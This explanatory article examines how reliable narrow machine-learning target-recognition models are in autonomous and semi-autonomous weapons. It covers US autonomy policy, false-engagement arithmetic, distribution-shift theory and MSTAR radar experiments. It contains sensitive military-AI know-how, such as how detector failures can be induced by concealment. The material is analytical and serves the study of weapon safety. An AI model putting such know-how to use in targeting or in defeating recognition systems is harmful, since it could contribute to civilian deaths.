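# Narrow AI in autonomous weapons: reliability when a model is trained for one battlefield task

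## What a narrow targeting model is and what reliability means

Narrow AI in weapons is software that has learned from examples to do one job within an attack, such as finding armoured vehicles in a drone's video or keeping the drone pointed at one of them. The learned part, which engineers call a model, is a large set of numbers adjusted during training until the software gives the right answers on labelled images or signals. A narrow model is trained for one task, on a limited set of targets, sensors and surroundings. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from broad data and serve many tasks. Most AI that guides weapons today is narrow. A small model runs on a cheap computer inside the weapon, so the weapon can keep working after jamming cuts its radio link to a pilot.

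Automatic target recognition is the military name for software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data. Before this software existed, radar operators told bombers from fighters by the sound of the returning signal. Learned models have since replaced many of the hand-made methods, and some armed forces now let a weapon act on a model's output without a person checking it first. Whether a commander can depend on such a weapon is a question of reliability, which is a narrower and more demanding idea than advertised accuracy.

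### Autonomous weapons, terminal guidance and decision support

Much of the public debate borrows its vocabulary from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Its glossary calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more help from an operator. That covers a weapon that an operator watches and can stop, provided it could complete the attack without further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision of the original 2012 policy dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters less than it seems because the glossary also defines an operator as a person. US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The directive's wording may soon change,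 since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The definition depends mostly on the word "select". If a person selects the target and the weapon only carries out the attack, the Department classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, however advanced its software. Weapons with terminal guidance, which steers them automatically in the last part of the flight, usually fall into this category. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could pursue a chosen target after losing the data link, but a human pilot flew them until the final dive. This example comes from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal and policy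 analysis published after the memorandum.

The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. A drone sent against six particular tanks on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres is autonomous, even though both could carry identical software. Just Security describes a case that fits neither category well, in which a swarm is sent against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still selected them.

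A real strike in July 2026 raised a similar difficulty. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators directed the drone to the station, and its onboard software then appears to have picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. On a literal reading, the software selected the target, but a defender of the narrower reading could answer that the station was the target and the software only chose where to hit it.

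Just Security concludes that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through the choice to let it act alone. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. This choice affects reliability because an operator might catch a recognition error, while the same error leads directly to an explosion when the weapon acts alone.

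Decision-support software sorts sensor data and proposes or ranks targets, but a person orders the attack. The Pentagon puts its own AI in this category. An official said in a statement that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so this may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. There is a good case for that in law and policy, but the distinction is still useful for measuring reliability, because the error rate of an advisory tool depends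 on how carefully someone reviews its advice, while a weapon that attacks alone has only its own error rate.

### From search to attack

The military calls the steps of an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, according to CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank. A simplified version for a camera-guided drone has five steps.

In the search, the drone flies to an area and scans it with its camera, relying mostly on ordinary navigation and autopilot software. Next, in detection, a learned model outputs boxes around possible objects in each video frame, each with a score between 0 and 1. Classification then labels each box, for example as "tank" or "truck". In many current designs, one network detects and classifies in a single pass, but the two steps can still fail separately, since a model can find a vehicle and mislabel it.

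Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame so that the software can follow one vehicle as it moves, turns or passes behind a tree. Some trackers are learned, while others use older methods that compare small patches of the image. The attack itself combines conventional steering and a conventional fuze with a rule for when to strike. People usually write that rule by hand, for example "attack if the label is *tank*, the score is above 0.8 and the position is inside the permitted area".

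A learned model typically performs detection and classification, and sometimes tracking. It supplies a label and a score, and a written rule determines whether they trigger an attack. Autonomy and machine learning are therefore separate properties of a weapon. A drone can use a learned model for terminal guidance without being autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no learned model. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* criticized the Pentagon for never having formally defined "AI-enabled".

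### Five ways a model can be narrow

A targeting model can be narrow in at least five ways, and a weapon can stay within four of these limits while exceeding the fifth. Together the limits describe the model's training conditions, which are the targets, sensors, places, seasons and enemy behaviour represented in its training data. The table sets an invented vehicle detector beside the types of change that can require a new senior review of an autonomous weapon the Department of Defense has already approved. The Department requires the review if the changes are substantial enough to fall outside that approval.

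| Kind of narrowness | What the training covers | A change outside it | Matching ground for a new US review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding vehicles | Telling working vehicles from wrecks | Intended mission set |
| Target classes | Three types of tank, two of truck | A new type of tank, or a combine harvester | Intended target sets |
| Sensor and viewpoint | A daylight camera looking down from 150 metres | A thermal camera, or a view from the side | None by name |
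| Surroundings | Farmland in summer | Snow, smoke or a city street | Intended operational environments |
| Enemy behaviour | Uncovered vehicles on open ground | Netting, added armour or decoys | Expected adversarial countermeasures |

The match is close, but the Department's list omits a change of lens, which matters a good deal to an image detector. The remaining ground for review is a change in the system's algorithms. That would presumably cover a new camera if engineers retrained the model for it, but not a different lens if a unit fitted one and kept the old model.

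A classifier that must choose among five labels will give one of them to anything it is shown, so a harvester is labelled as whichever vehicle it most resembles. Designers reduce this problem by adding a "none of these" label or ignoring low scores, but neither remedy guarantees a low score for an object absent from the training data.

Narrowness also has an advantage for testers, because they can write down what to check when a model has only one job. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, repeated in the directive, is that a capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. But the list of checks grows quickly. Ten target types, two sensors, three bands of altitude, four seasons, five kinds of terrain and three degrees of concealment make 3,600 combinations.

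### Written rules and learned behaviour

Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. It identifies radars by signature matching. A receiver picks up a radar signal, software compares the signal's measurable features with a stored library of enemy radars, and the Harpy dives at the transmitter if there is a match.

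Statistical signature matching compares a measured signal x with each type of target c in a library. For each type, the software computes p(x | c), the probability of receiving such a signal if the source were of type c, and picks the type for which this probability is highest. An engineer can read the library entries and work out beforehand which signals would count as a match. The weakness is that although a Harpy can home on a transmitter of the right type, the signal doesn't show what is next to the transmitter.

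Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, and Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, use a different kind of written logic. Their radars measure an object's speed, height and course, and the software checks whether these measurements and any reply to an electronic identification query meet set conditions. In automatic mode, the system can fire when an object meets all of them. Crews supervise both systems. The Pentagon exempts such supervised defences from its senior review when they protect crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people.

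Simpler targeting software that follows written rules can also fail badly. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry attributed the loss partly to classification criteria so broad that a friendly aircraft could meet them, and partly to the probable failure of the jet's identification transponder. Because the rules were written out, investigators could find the criterion responsible and engineers could change it.

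In learned recognition, nobody writes a rule that a tank has a turret and tracks. Instead, the model is trained on thousands of labelled images. It predicts a label, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers to reduce it. This repeats until the model makes few errors on the labelled images. What the model responds to is spread over all those numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about how it will label a half-hidden vehicle in fog. Engineers have to run the model on such pictures and count how often it is right. Militaries want these models because they can recognise a tank from angles and behind obstacles for which no one could have written adequate rules.

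*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) rightly calls many AI-enabled weapons black boxes for this reason. It also says machine-learning systems can adapt in real time, which is misleading for most narrow models because their internal numbers normally stay fixed between updates. Their output changes because the picture changes. A fixed model at least gives the same answer to the same input every time, so its test results become outdated when the inputs change, not simply with time.

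### Reliability and its two errors

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job under stated conditions for a stated time or mission. The claim "this drone is 90% reliable" is incomplete without the job (hit a moving tank), the conditions (daylight, no jamming, open ground) and the mission (one flight of up to 30 minutes). Diplomats have also argued over the word. In September 2026, the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements that autonomous weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" from a United Nations draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of Washington Post reporting.

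A single percentage cannot describe a targeting system's reliability, because the system can fail in two ways. It can miss, which means it does not successfully attack a valid target that is present. This wastes a weapon and may leave soldiers exposed. It can also commit a false engagement, an attack on something that is not a valid target, which can kill civilians or friendly troops.

The Department of Defense uses a related term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The two terms overlap but are not identical. If an operator mistakes a farm truck for a military one and locks the drone onto it, the strike is a false engagement but not an unintended one, because the drone hit the target the operator intended.

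Raising the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the weapon attack fewer wrong objects, but it also makes it miss more real tanks. The Pentagon's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not qualify, even though it makes no false engagements. People have to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable, because test results can't determine that.

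When real targets are rare, a model can have high overall accuracy and still often make the more dangerous error of flagging something that isn't a target. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tanks and wrongly flags only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag, on average, 9 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. It would label 999 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%, yet more than half of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. If the same model guides a drone whose pilot has already chosen a tank, and two other vehicles are in view, the chance that it wrongly flags either of them is about 2%. The model is the same, but the pilot has removed nearly all the opportunities for a false engagement. This is the practical reason for separating terminal guidance from autonomous search.

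A longer search also gives the model more chances to make a false detection. At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute search produces 18,000 frames, so a model with one false detection per 10,000 frames would make about two per search. Designers therefore tend to require a detection to persist over several frames before the weapon may act on it. This filters out momentary errors but does little when a harvester looks like a tank to the model in every frame.

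### Why model accuracy is not weapon reliability

Recognition is one link in the chain, and the weapon needs all of them. Take illustrative success rates of 0.95 for launch, 0.9 for navigation to the area, 0.9 for recognition, 0.9 for tracking and 0.95 for the fuze. If the links are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the probability that the whole attack works is their product:

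0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66

Every part works at least nine times in ten, but about one attack in three fails. Perfect recognition would raise the overall success rate only to 0.73. A manufacturer could therefore accurately report that a new model recognises 99% of targets even though the weapon fails in more than a quarter of attacks.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in fog, which harms both recognition and tracking. If the two always failed on the same flights, they would both succeed 90% of the time instead of 81%, and the total would rise to 0.73. But when failures are shared across drones, sending several helps less. With five independent attempts at 0.66 each, the chance that all five fail is about 0.5%. If the failures all come from a cause that affects every drone alike, such as the weather that day or a kind of camouflage their shared model cannot handle,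 the five drones fail together and the chance of at least one success stays at 0.66.

The probabilities can still be multiplied when the stages are not independent, if each one is conditional on the stages before it. The figure for recognition, for example, should be the chance of recognition given that this drone launched, reached this area and is now filming in these conditions. Such figures are hard to get. The most commonly available figure is a model's accuracy on stored test images, and using it in the calculation assumes that those images resemble what the drone will film on the day.

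The product also leaves out false engagements. These happen when a non-target comes into view, the model mistakes it for a target, nobody intervenes, and the tracker and fuze work. Better trackers and fuzes make that last step more likely, so an upgrade that improves a weapon's hit rate can also make its recognition mistakes more deadly.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on photographs of clean tanks in summer fields may be given images of muddy tanks under netting in the snow. The software will keep producing labels and scores without malfunctioning, but it may give high scores to wrong labels. The shift may be slight and harmless, or it may reduce a recognition rate of 0.9 to something far lower, and the effect cannot be predicted from the old test figure. Such shifts are routine in war because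 seasons change, units move, and the enemy has every reason to make its forces look different from the training data.

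## Why performance can fall outside the training conditions

A test score is an average over one collection of pictures. If the mix of pictures changes, the average changes too, even though nobody has touched the model. Machine-learning theory describes this with two probability distributions. P produces the pictures x and correct labels y that engineers train and test on, and Q produces the ones the weapon meets in use. The expected error of a model h is its average loss. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right label costs 0, this is just the probability of a wrong label:

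R_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from P

R_Q(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from Q

Training reduces a model's average error on the training pictures, and a test on held-back pictures from the same collection estimates R_P, its expected error under the training conditions. A commander needs to know R_Q, its expected error under the conditions where the weapon is used. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model optimised for low R_P can have a much higher R_Q.

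Suppose a detector mislabels 4% of vehicles on clear ground and 30% in snow, and 5% of the test pictures show snow. Its test error is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 5%. In a winter when 80% of the pictures show snow, its error rises to 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.30, or about 25%, even though its error rate in each condition is unchanged.

Testers who know the new mix can correct for it by weighting each test picture by its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Liu and colleagues describe the same method, importance reweighting, as a way to train models. Each snow picture here would get a weight of 16, so in a test set of 1,000 pictures, the 50 with snow would carry 80% of the total weight. The method cannot correct for snow if the test set contains no snow pictures.

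### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives formulas for three ways P and Q can differ.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. For example, a tank in snow should still be labelled a tank, but the model has seen few pictures like it. Night-time, a blurred camera or a worn camera mounting can also cause this kind of shift.

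In a label shift, the share of each label p(y) changes, but p(x | y) stays the same, so each kind of object looks as it did before. This happens when a front line moves from empty farmland into a town and civilian vehicles go from half of all vehicles to 99 in 100. The model still misses the same fraction of tanks and wrongly flags the same fraction of cars, but because there are now far more cars per tank, cars make up a larger share of the vehicles it flags. A type of vehicle absent from the training data is the extreme case, because its share rises from zero.

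In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. If the enemy captures a friendly tank and puts it back into service, a picture that was correctly labeled "friendly" should now be labeled "enemy". A better camera or more pictures with the old labels would not help. This is a concept shift if the model labels tanks as friendly or enemy. If it only names the type of tank, its answer is still correct, and the mistake is in the written rule that treats every tank of that type as friendly.

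Real changes usually combine these. Winter brings snow, but it may also bring white paint and fewer civilian cars on the roads.

### A bound on the error in use

The standard result on how far R_Q can exceed R_P comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models with two possible labels, such as "tank" and "not a tank". Let H be the class of models that training could produce, for example every possible setting of one network's internal numbers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

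R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

R_P(h) is the error under training conditions, which an ordinary test estimates.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the two sets of pictures are for models of this class. Any two models in H can be compared by how often they disagree on training-type pictures and how often they disagree on field pictures. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair can produce. If two versions of a detector disagree on 2% of summer pictures and 32% of winter ones, half the divergence is at least 0.30. The calculation needs no labels, since it only compares the models' answers. But *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that finding the pair with the largest gap is hard in practice. Ben-David and colleagues therefore approximate the divergence by training a separate classifier to tell the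 two sets of pictures apart. The estimated divergence is smaller when that classifier does worse.

The square-root term allows for error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled pictures of each kind. The VC dimension, v, is the largest number of pictures for which the class contains a model matching every possible assignment of labels. It is 3 for straight lines that divide points on a plane, but it can run into the millions for neural networks. With v at one million, bringing the square-root term down to 0.1 would take about 80 billion pictures from each set of conditions. For a real detector, the bound is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it should not be expected to give a certified limit on the detector's error.

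The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error under P and Q that any single model in H achieves. Suppose tanks of the captured type appear in 20% of the pictures before and after the change, and the right answer flips for all of them. Any model that works from the picture alone must get each of these pictures wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.2. The divergence is zero because the pictures are the same, so an engineer who looked only at unlabelled drone video would see no shift.

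The proof compares h with h*, the model with the lowest combined error. When h mislabels a field picture, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the field. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under training conditions by at most half the divergence. Under training conditions, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*) of the time. Combining these limits gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

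If the test error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.20 and λ is 0.06, the error in use is at most 0.31, again leaving out the sampling term. This is an upper bound, so the actual error could still be 0.05. Like any single error rate, it also doesn't distinguish misses from false detections.

### What the bound cannot guarantee

The biggest gap is λ, because engineers need labelled pictures from the field to measure it. With enough of those pictures, they could measure R_Q directly, without the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the best joint model, not absolute, because they assume very little about how the two sets of conditions are related.

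*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own, even in the favourable case where the same picture always has the same right label. For any learning method, there are problems with a small divergence, and others with a small λ, on which the method has at least a one-half probability of producing a rule that is wrong at least half the time. One example places training points at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all labelled 0, and field points at the even multiples in between, all labelled 1. Simple threshold rules can barely separate the two sets, yet the best rule for the training points is wrong on nearly every field point.

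Engineers often try to reduce the divergence by training a network to convert pictures from both settings into internal features that look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which this does harm. Training points lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. Field points lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. The rule "1 if the point is between −½ and 1½" labels every point correctly in both settings. Shifting both sets to lie between 0 and 1, so that they overlap exactly, reduces the divergence to zero, but the upper half is then labeled 1 in training and the lower half is labeled 1 in the field. Any label a rule gives a point is now right in one setting and wrong in the other, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

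Aligning the features of training and field data is especially risky under label shift, when the shares of the labels differ between the two. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that under label shift, better alignment raises a lower bound on the combined error across both datasets. For example, suppose half of the vehicles in the training pictures are tanks, but only one in 100 in the field pictures is. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the model flags the same share of vehicles as tanks in both. A model that is perfect on the training data would therefore flag half of the vehicles in the field, nearly all of them civilian.

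### Shortcuts and underspecification

The difficulty is greatest when training and deployment pictures do not overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a square divided into quarters, with training points only in the upper left and lower right and deployment points only in the other two. Let the horizontal position stand for a vehicle's shape and the vertical position for its background. If every tank in the training pictures is in a field and every truck is on a road, the rules "a turret means a tank" and "a field means a tank" give the same answer for every training picture. They give opposite answers when the tanks are on roads and the trucks are in fields, and the training data cannot show which rule is right. The paper concludes that adaptation is impossible in such a case without overlap or some further assumption, and that success often depends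 entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

The rule about fields is a shortcut, or what statisticians call a spurious correlation, because it relies on a pattern that accompanies the right label in the training data but doesn't make the label right. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle whose navigation software repeatedly encounters trees near warehouses and comes to rely on the connection. Training only reduces the error on the labelled pictures, so a model can learn any pattern that helps with those pictures, even a coincidental one. From a drone at 150 metres, a large patch of green may well be an easier signal than the few dark pixels of a turret. Holding back some pictures for testing doesn't expose the shortcut if they come from the same collection,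 since the tanks in those pictures are standing in fields too.

The link between vehicles and backgrounds usually has exceptions, which make a model's reliance on background harder to detect. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test pictures show the usual combinations of vehicle and background and 50 show unusual ones. Model A relies on shape and is right 96% of the time on both kinds. Model B relies mostly on background and gets all of the usual pictures right, but only 10 of the unusual ones. Both score 96% on the test. If half of the pictures in the field are unusual, A still scores 96% but B scores 60%.

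Engineers call such a task underspecified, because the training data and the test leave open which of several equally good models they will get. Two training runs can use the same data and code, differ only in their random starting numbers, and still produce models that rely on different features. The divergence in the Ben-David bound captures the same problem, since it is large when two models can agree under training conditions but disagree outside them. Scoring the 50 unusual pictures separately would have exposed model B. But a tester would have to suspect the background before knowing to separate those pictures, and the shortcut could just as well be a shadow, a camera's colour balance or the text a particular drone prints over its video.

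Puscas calls a model brittle when it works very well within certain bounds but fails abruptly beyond them. In her example, a model trained on thousands of varied pictures of ships still fails to recognise a ship when the weather changes. Experiments are needed to measure how large such drops in performance are in practice, since the theory only shows that they can occur despite a good test score.

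### Why a model can be confident and wrong

The confidence score a model gives with a label is a poor measure of whether its training data included anything similar. A weapon could, in principle, hold back when its model is unsure, but this score would be an unreliable basis for doing so.

Many classifiers compute a raw number z for each label, then turn these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The score for label i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the labels. If a classifier gives a combine harvester a raw number of 6 for "tank" and 1 for each of four other labels, the score for "tank" is 403 / (403 + 11), or 0.97. Raw numbers of −4 for "tank" and −9 for the others give the same 0.97, because the score depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. An object that matches every label badly can therefore score as high as one that matches a single label well. Some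 detectors score each label separately, which removes this problem.

Performance can also fall because the model has to extrapolate. A model that told tanks from cars by length alone might use the score 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2 × (length in metres − 7). At 7 metres the score for "tank" is 0.5, and at 9 metres, the length of a real tank with its gun pointing forward, it is 0.98. A 14-metre lorry scores more than 0.999999. The lorry scores higher than the tank because it is further from the 7-metre dividing line, even though it is also further from everything in the training data. Real networks combine thousands of features, but the same thing can happen along any of them. The usual training loss makes this worse because it keeps falling as the score for the correct label approaches 1. Training therefore pushes scores towards the extremes on familiar pictures and puts no limit on them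 elsewhere. This is why there are separate methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers can calibrate a model so that about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are tanks. But this calibration holds only for pictures with the same distribution as the data the engineers used.

### How many alarms are right

Label shift can ruin a calibrated score even when every vehicle looks exactly as it did in training. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of real targets that the model flags, f the false-positive rate, the share of other objects that it flags, and π the share of objects that are targets. The share of alarms that are right is

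sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

The table shows this for 10,000 objects, first with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, then with the worse rates that a covariate shift might produce.

| Targets among the objects | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| One in 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
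| Half | 80% | 3% | 4,000 | 150 | 96% |
| One in 100 | 80% | 3% | 80 | 297 | 21% |

A test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects understates the effect of the covariate shift. On that set, the share of correct alarms falls only from 99% to 96%, but where targets are rare, the same shift lowers it from about 50% to about 20%. If the weapon attacks on every alarm, nearly 80% of its attacks are then false engagements.

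A score also means something different when targets are rare. If half the objects in the data are tanks, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a tank. If only one object in 100 is a tank, the same image gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Getting back to a 90% chance would mean raising the threshold to about 0.999, and the model would then miss many more tanks. Engineers can make this correction if they know the new share of targets, but on a moving front line they will often have to guess. The alternative is a model with a much lower false-positive rate. With 95% sensitivity and one target in 100, it could mistake only about one in 940 non-targets for a target if 90% of its alarms were to be right.

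### An enemy who chooses the inputs

These calculations assume that objects are drawn at random from some distribution, even if it differs from the training distribution. Ben-David and colleagues assume independent draws from each of their two distributions. Developers often go further and assume that training, testing and use share one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. That assumption is a fair approximation for some civilian products, but in war some of the input comes from people who want the model to fail.

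A detector might miss a vehicle every time under 10 of 1,000 possible coverings and never miss it under the other 990. If a test picks coverings at random, the expected miss rate is 1%. An enemy who discovers one of the 10 can use it on every vehicle, which raises the miss rate to 100%. In general, random sampling estimates the average error rate, Σ pₖeₖ, where pₖ is how often condition k occurs and eₖ is the error rate in it. An enemy who can choose any condition can raise the error rate to the largest eₖ, which can be 1 even when the average is very low.

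The enemy can adapt by noticing which vehicles come back and copying them, without understanding or accessing the software. The results of successive attacks are then no longer independent, because each attack affects what the next drone will see.

Covering a vehicle takes time and material, and a tank still has to move and shoot, so the realistic worst case is the worst an enemy can actually do. One way to train for that is distributionally robust optimisation, which Liu and colleagues describe. It minimises the largest error over a chosen set of distributions instead of the error under one. This is a sensible approach, but it only protects against the distributions the engineers included, and the enemy may create conditions outside that set.

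### The case for narrow tasks

There is still a strong argument for narrow models. Reliability only has meaning under stated conditions, so a weapon needs a model that works within its operating limits rather than everywhere, and people who keep it within those limits. People partly choose the distribution Q. For example, a commander who refuses to launch in snow removes snow from Q without retraining the model.

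Narrowing the task also makes complete testing feasible. Testing a detector on 3,600 combinations of target types and conditions takes 720,000 trials, at 200 per combination. Limiting it to three target types, one sensor, one altitude band, one season, two kinds of terrain and three degrees of concealment leaves 18 combinations, or 3,600 trials, which a well-funded programme could carry out. Complete testing isn't possible for a model that is supposed to handle anything, because nobody can list all the combinations to test.

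The Ben-David bound also supports the argument. If the weapon stays close to its training conditions, the divergence is small. If it has one well-defined job, a single model can probably do that job in both settings, so λ is small too. The bound generally favours small models for small jobs, because a simpler class of models tends to have a lower VC dimension and fewer pairs of models that could disagree. A class can be too simple, though. One containing only the answers "always tank" and "never tank" has no divergence, as Zhao and colleagues note, but is useless.

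The argument works best for a system like a fixed camera that watches the sky above a closed airfield for small drones. The viewpoint never changes, the staff know which friendly aircraft are flying, and testers can test the system exactly where it will operate. Terminal guidance has some of the same advantages, because the task lasts seconds and a pilot has just looked at the target vehicle and its surroundings.

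A model may still not have learned to handle every condition within its written limits. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's limits, so nobody claimed that it could read one. A rare European sign is inside them, but the detector may fail on it anyway because it appears in only a few training pictures. Written limits therefore support a claim of reliability only if the training data covers them, the list of conditions includes everything that affects the model, and someone can tell when the weapon has left them. Checking for unusual shadows before a launch is harder than checking for snow.

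A narrow task is an advantage, but the training data should still be varied, because a model trained on uniform data can keep relying on shortcuts. Designers of a detector that only has to find tanks can still train it on pictures of tanks on roads, in sheds and under snow, and of thousands of harvesters. They also need pictures from the place where it will be used. A theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* shows that, for one simple family of models, no amount of labelled training data can make up for having no sample from the field.

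The argument is weakest for a drone that searches a wide area of contested ground for vehicles, because one of the listed conditions is the enemy's behaviour, which neither the designer nor the commander can hold constant.

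## Experiments on target-recognition models in changed conditions

Some of the best-controlled experiments on changed conditions use radar images of parked vehicles, because the researchers know which vehicle is in each image and where the radar was. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, and combines echoes received at many points along the path of an aircraft, drone or satellite into a single image. Metal vehicles appear as clusters of bright points, usually with a dark shadow behind them, and the surrounding ground appears as a speckled texture called clutter.

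### MSTAR and the 99% score

For more than 25 years, the main test of vehicle recognition in radar images has been MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. The usual version contains images of ten military vehicles, including two Soviet tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, from nearly every direction. Under its standard operating conditions, researchers train a model on 3,671 images and test it on 3,203 others. The training images were taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17°, and the test images at 15°.

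In tests under extended operating conditions, researchers deliberately make the test images differ from the training images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the common changes: depression angles of up to 45°, different versions of the same tank or infantry carrier, and computer-generated noise.

Neural networks now score about 99% under MSTAR's standard conditions, which means about 32 errors on 3,203 test images. A new method that scores 99.2% makes about six fewer errors. That difference could be due to chance, since the standard error of a 99% score on this many images is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 3,203), or about 0.18 percentage points. Liu, Li and colleagues report in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

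A larger problem is that MSTAR's test images closely resemble its training images. Every vehicle sits at the centre of its picture on flat grass, and most of the public images come from one site. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared, as Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* A 2020 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, lists as one of MSTAR's main flaws that models can recognise targets at high rates even when the target is missing from the picture.

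### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

How much does a trained network actually use the clutter? Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured this for eight networks. They divided each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, then used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Let v be the network's raw score for the correct label when only certain regions are visible and faint noise replaces the others. With c for clutter, t for the vehicle and s for its shadow, the value of the clutter is

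φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(c, t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c, s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c, t, s) − v(t, s)]

Each bracket is the gain in score from revealing the clutter, and the weights average these gains over the six orders in which the three regions could be revealed. If the clutter added 6 to the score when revealed first and 3 when revealed later, its value would be 4.

All eight networks scored between 93% and 98% on the test, but the clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest test accuracy, ConvNeXt-Tiny at 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which contributed 50%, compared with 27% for the vehicle. AM-CNN scored one point lower, at 97.2%, with a clutter share of only 27%, so choosing between the two on test accuracy would favor the network that relied more on clutter.

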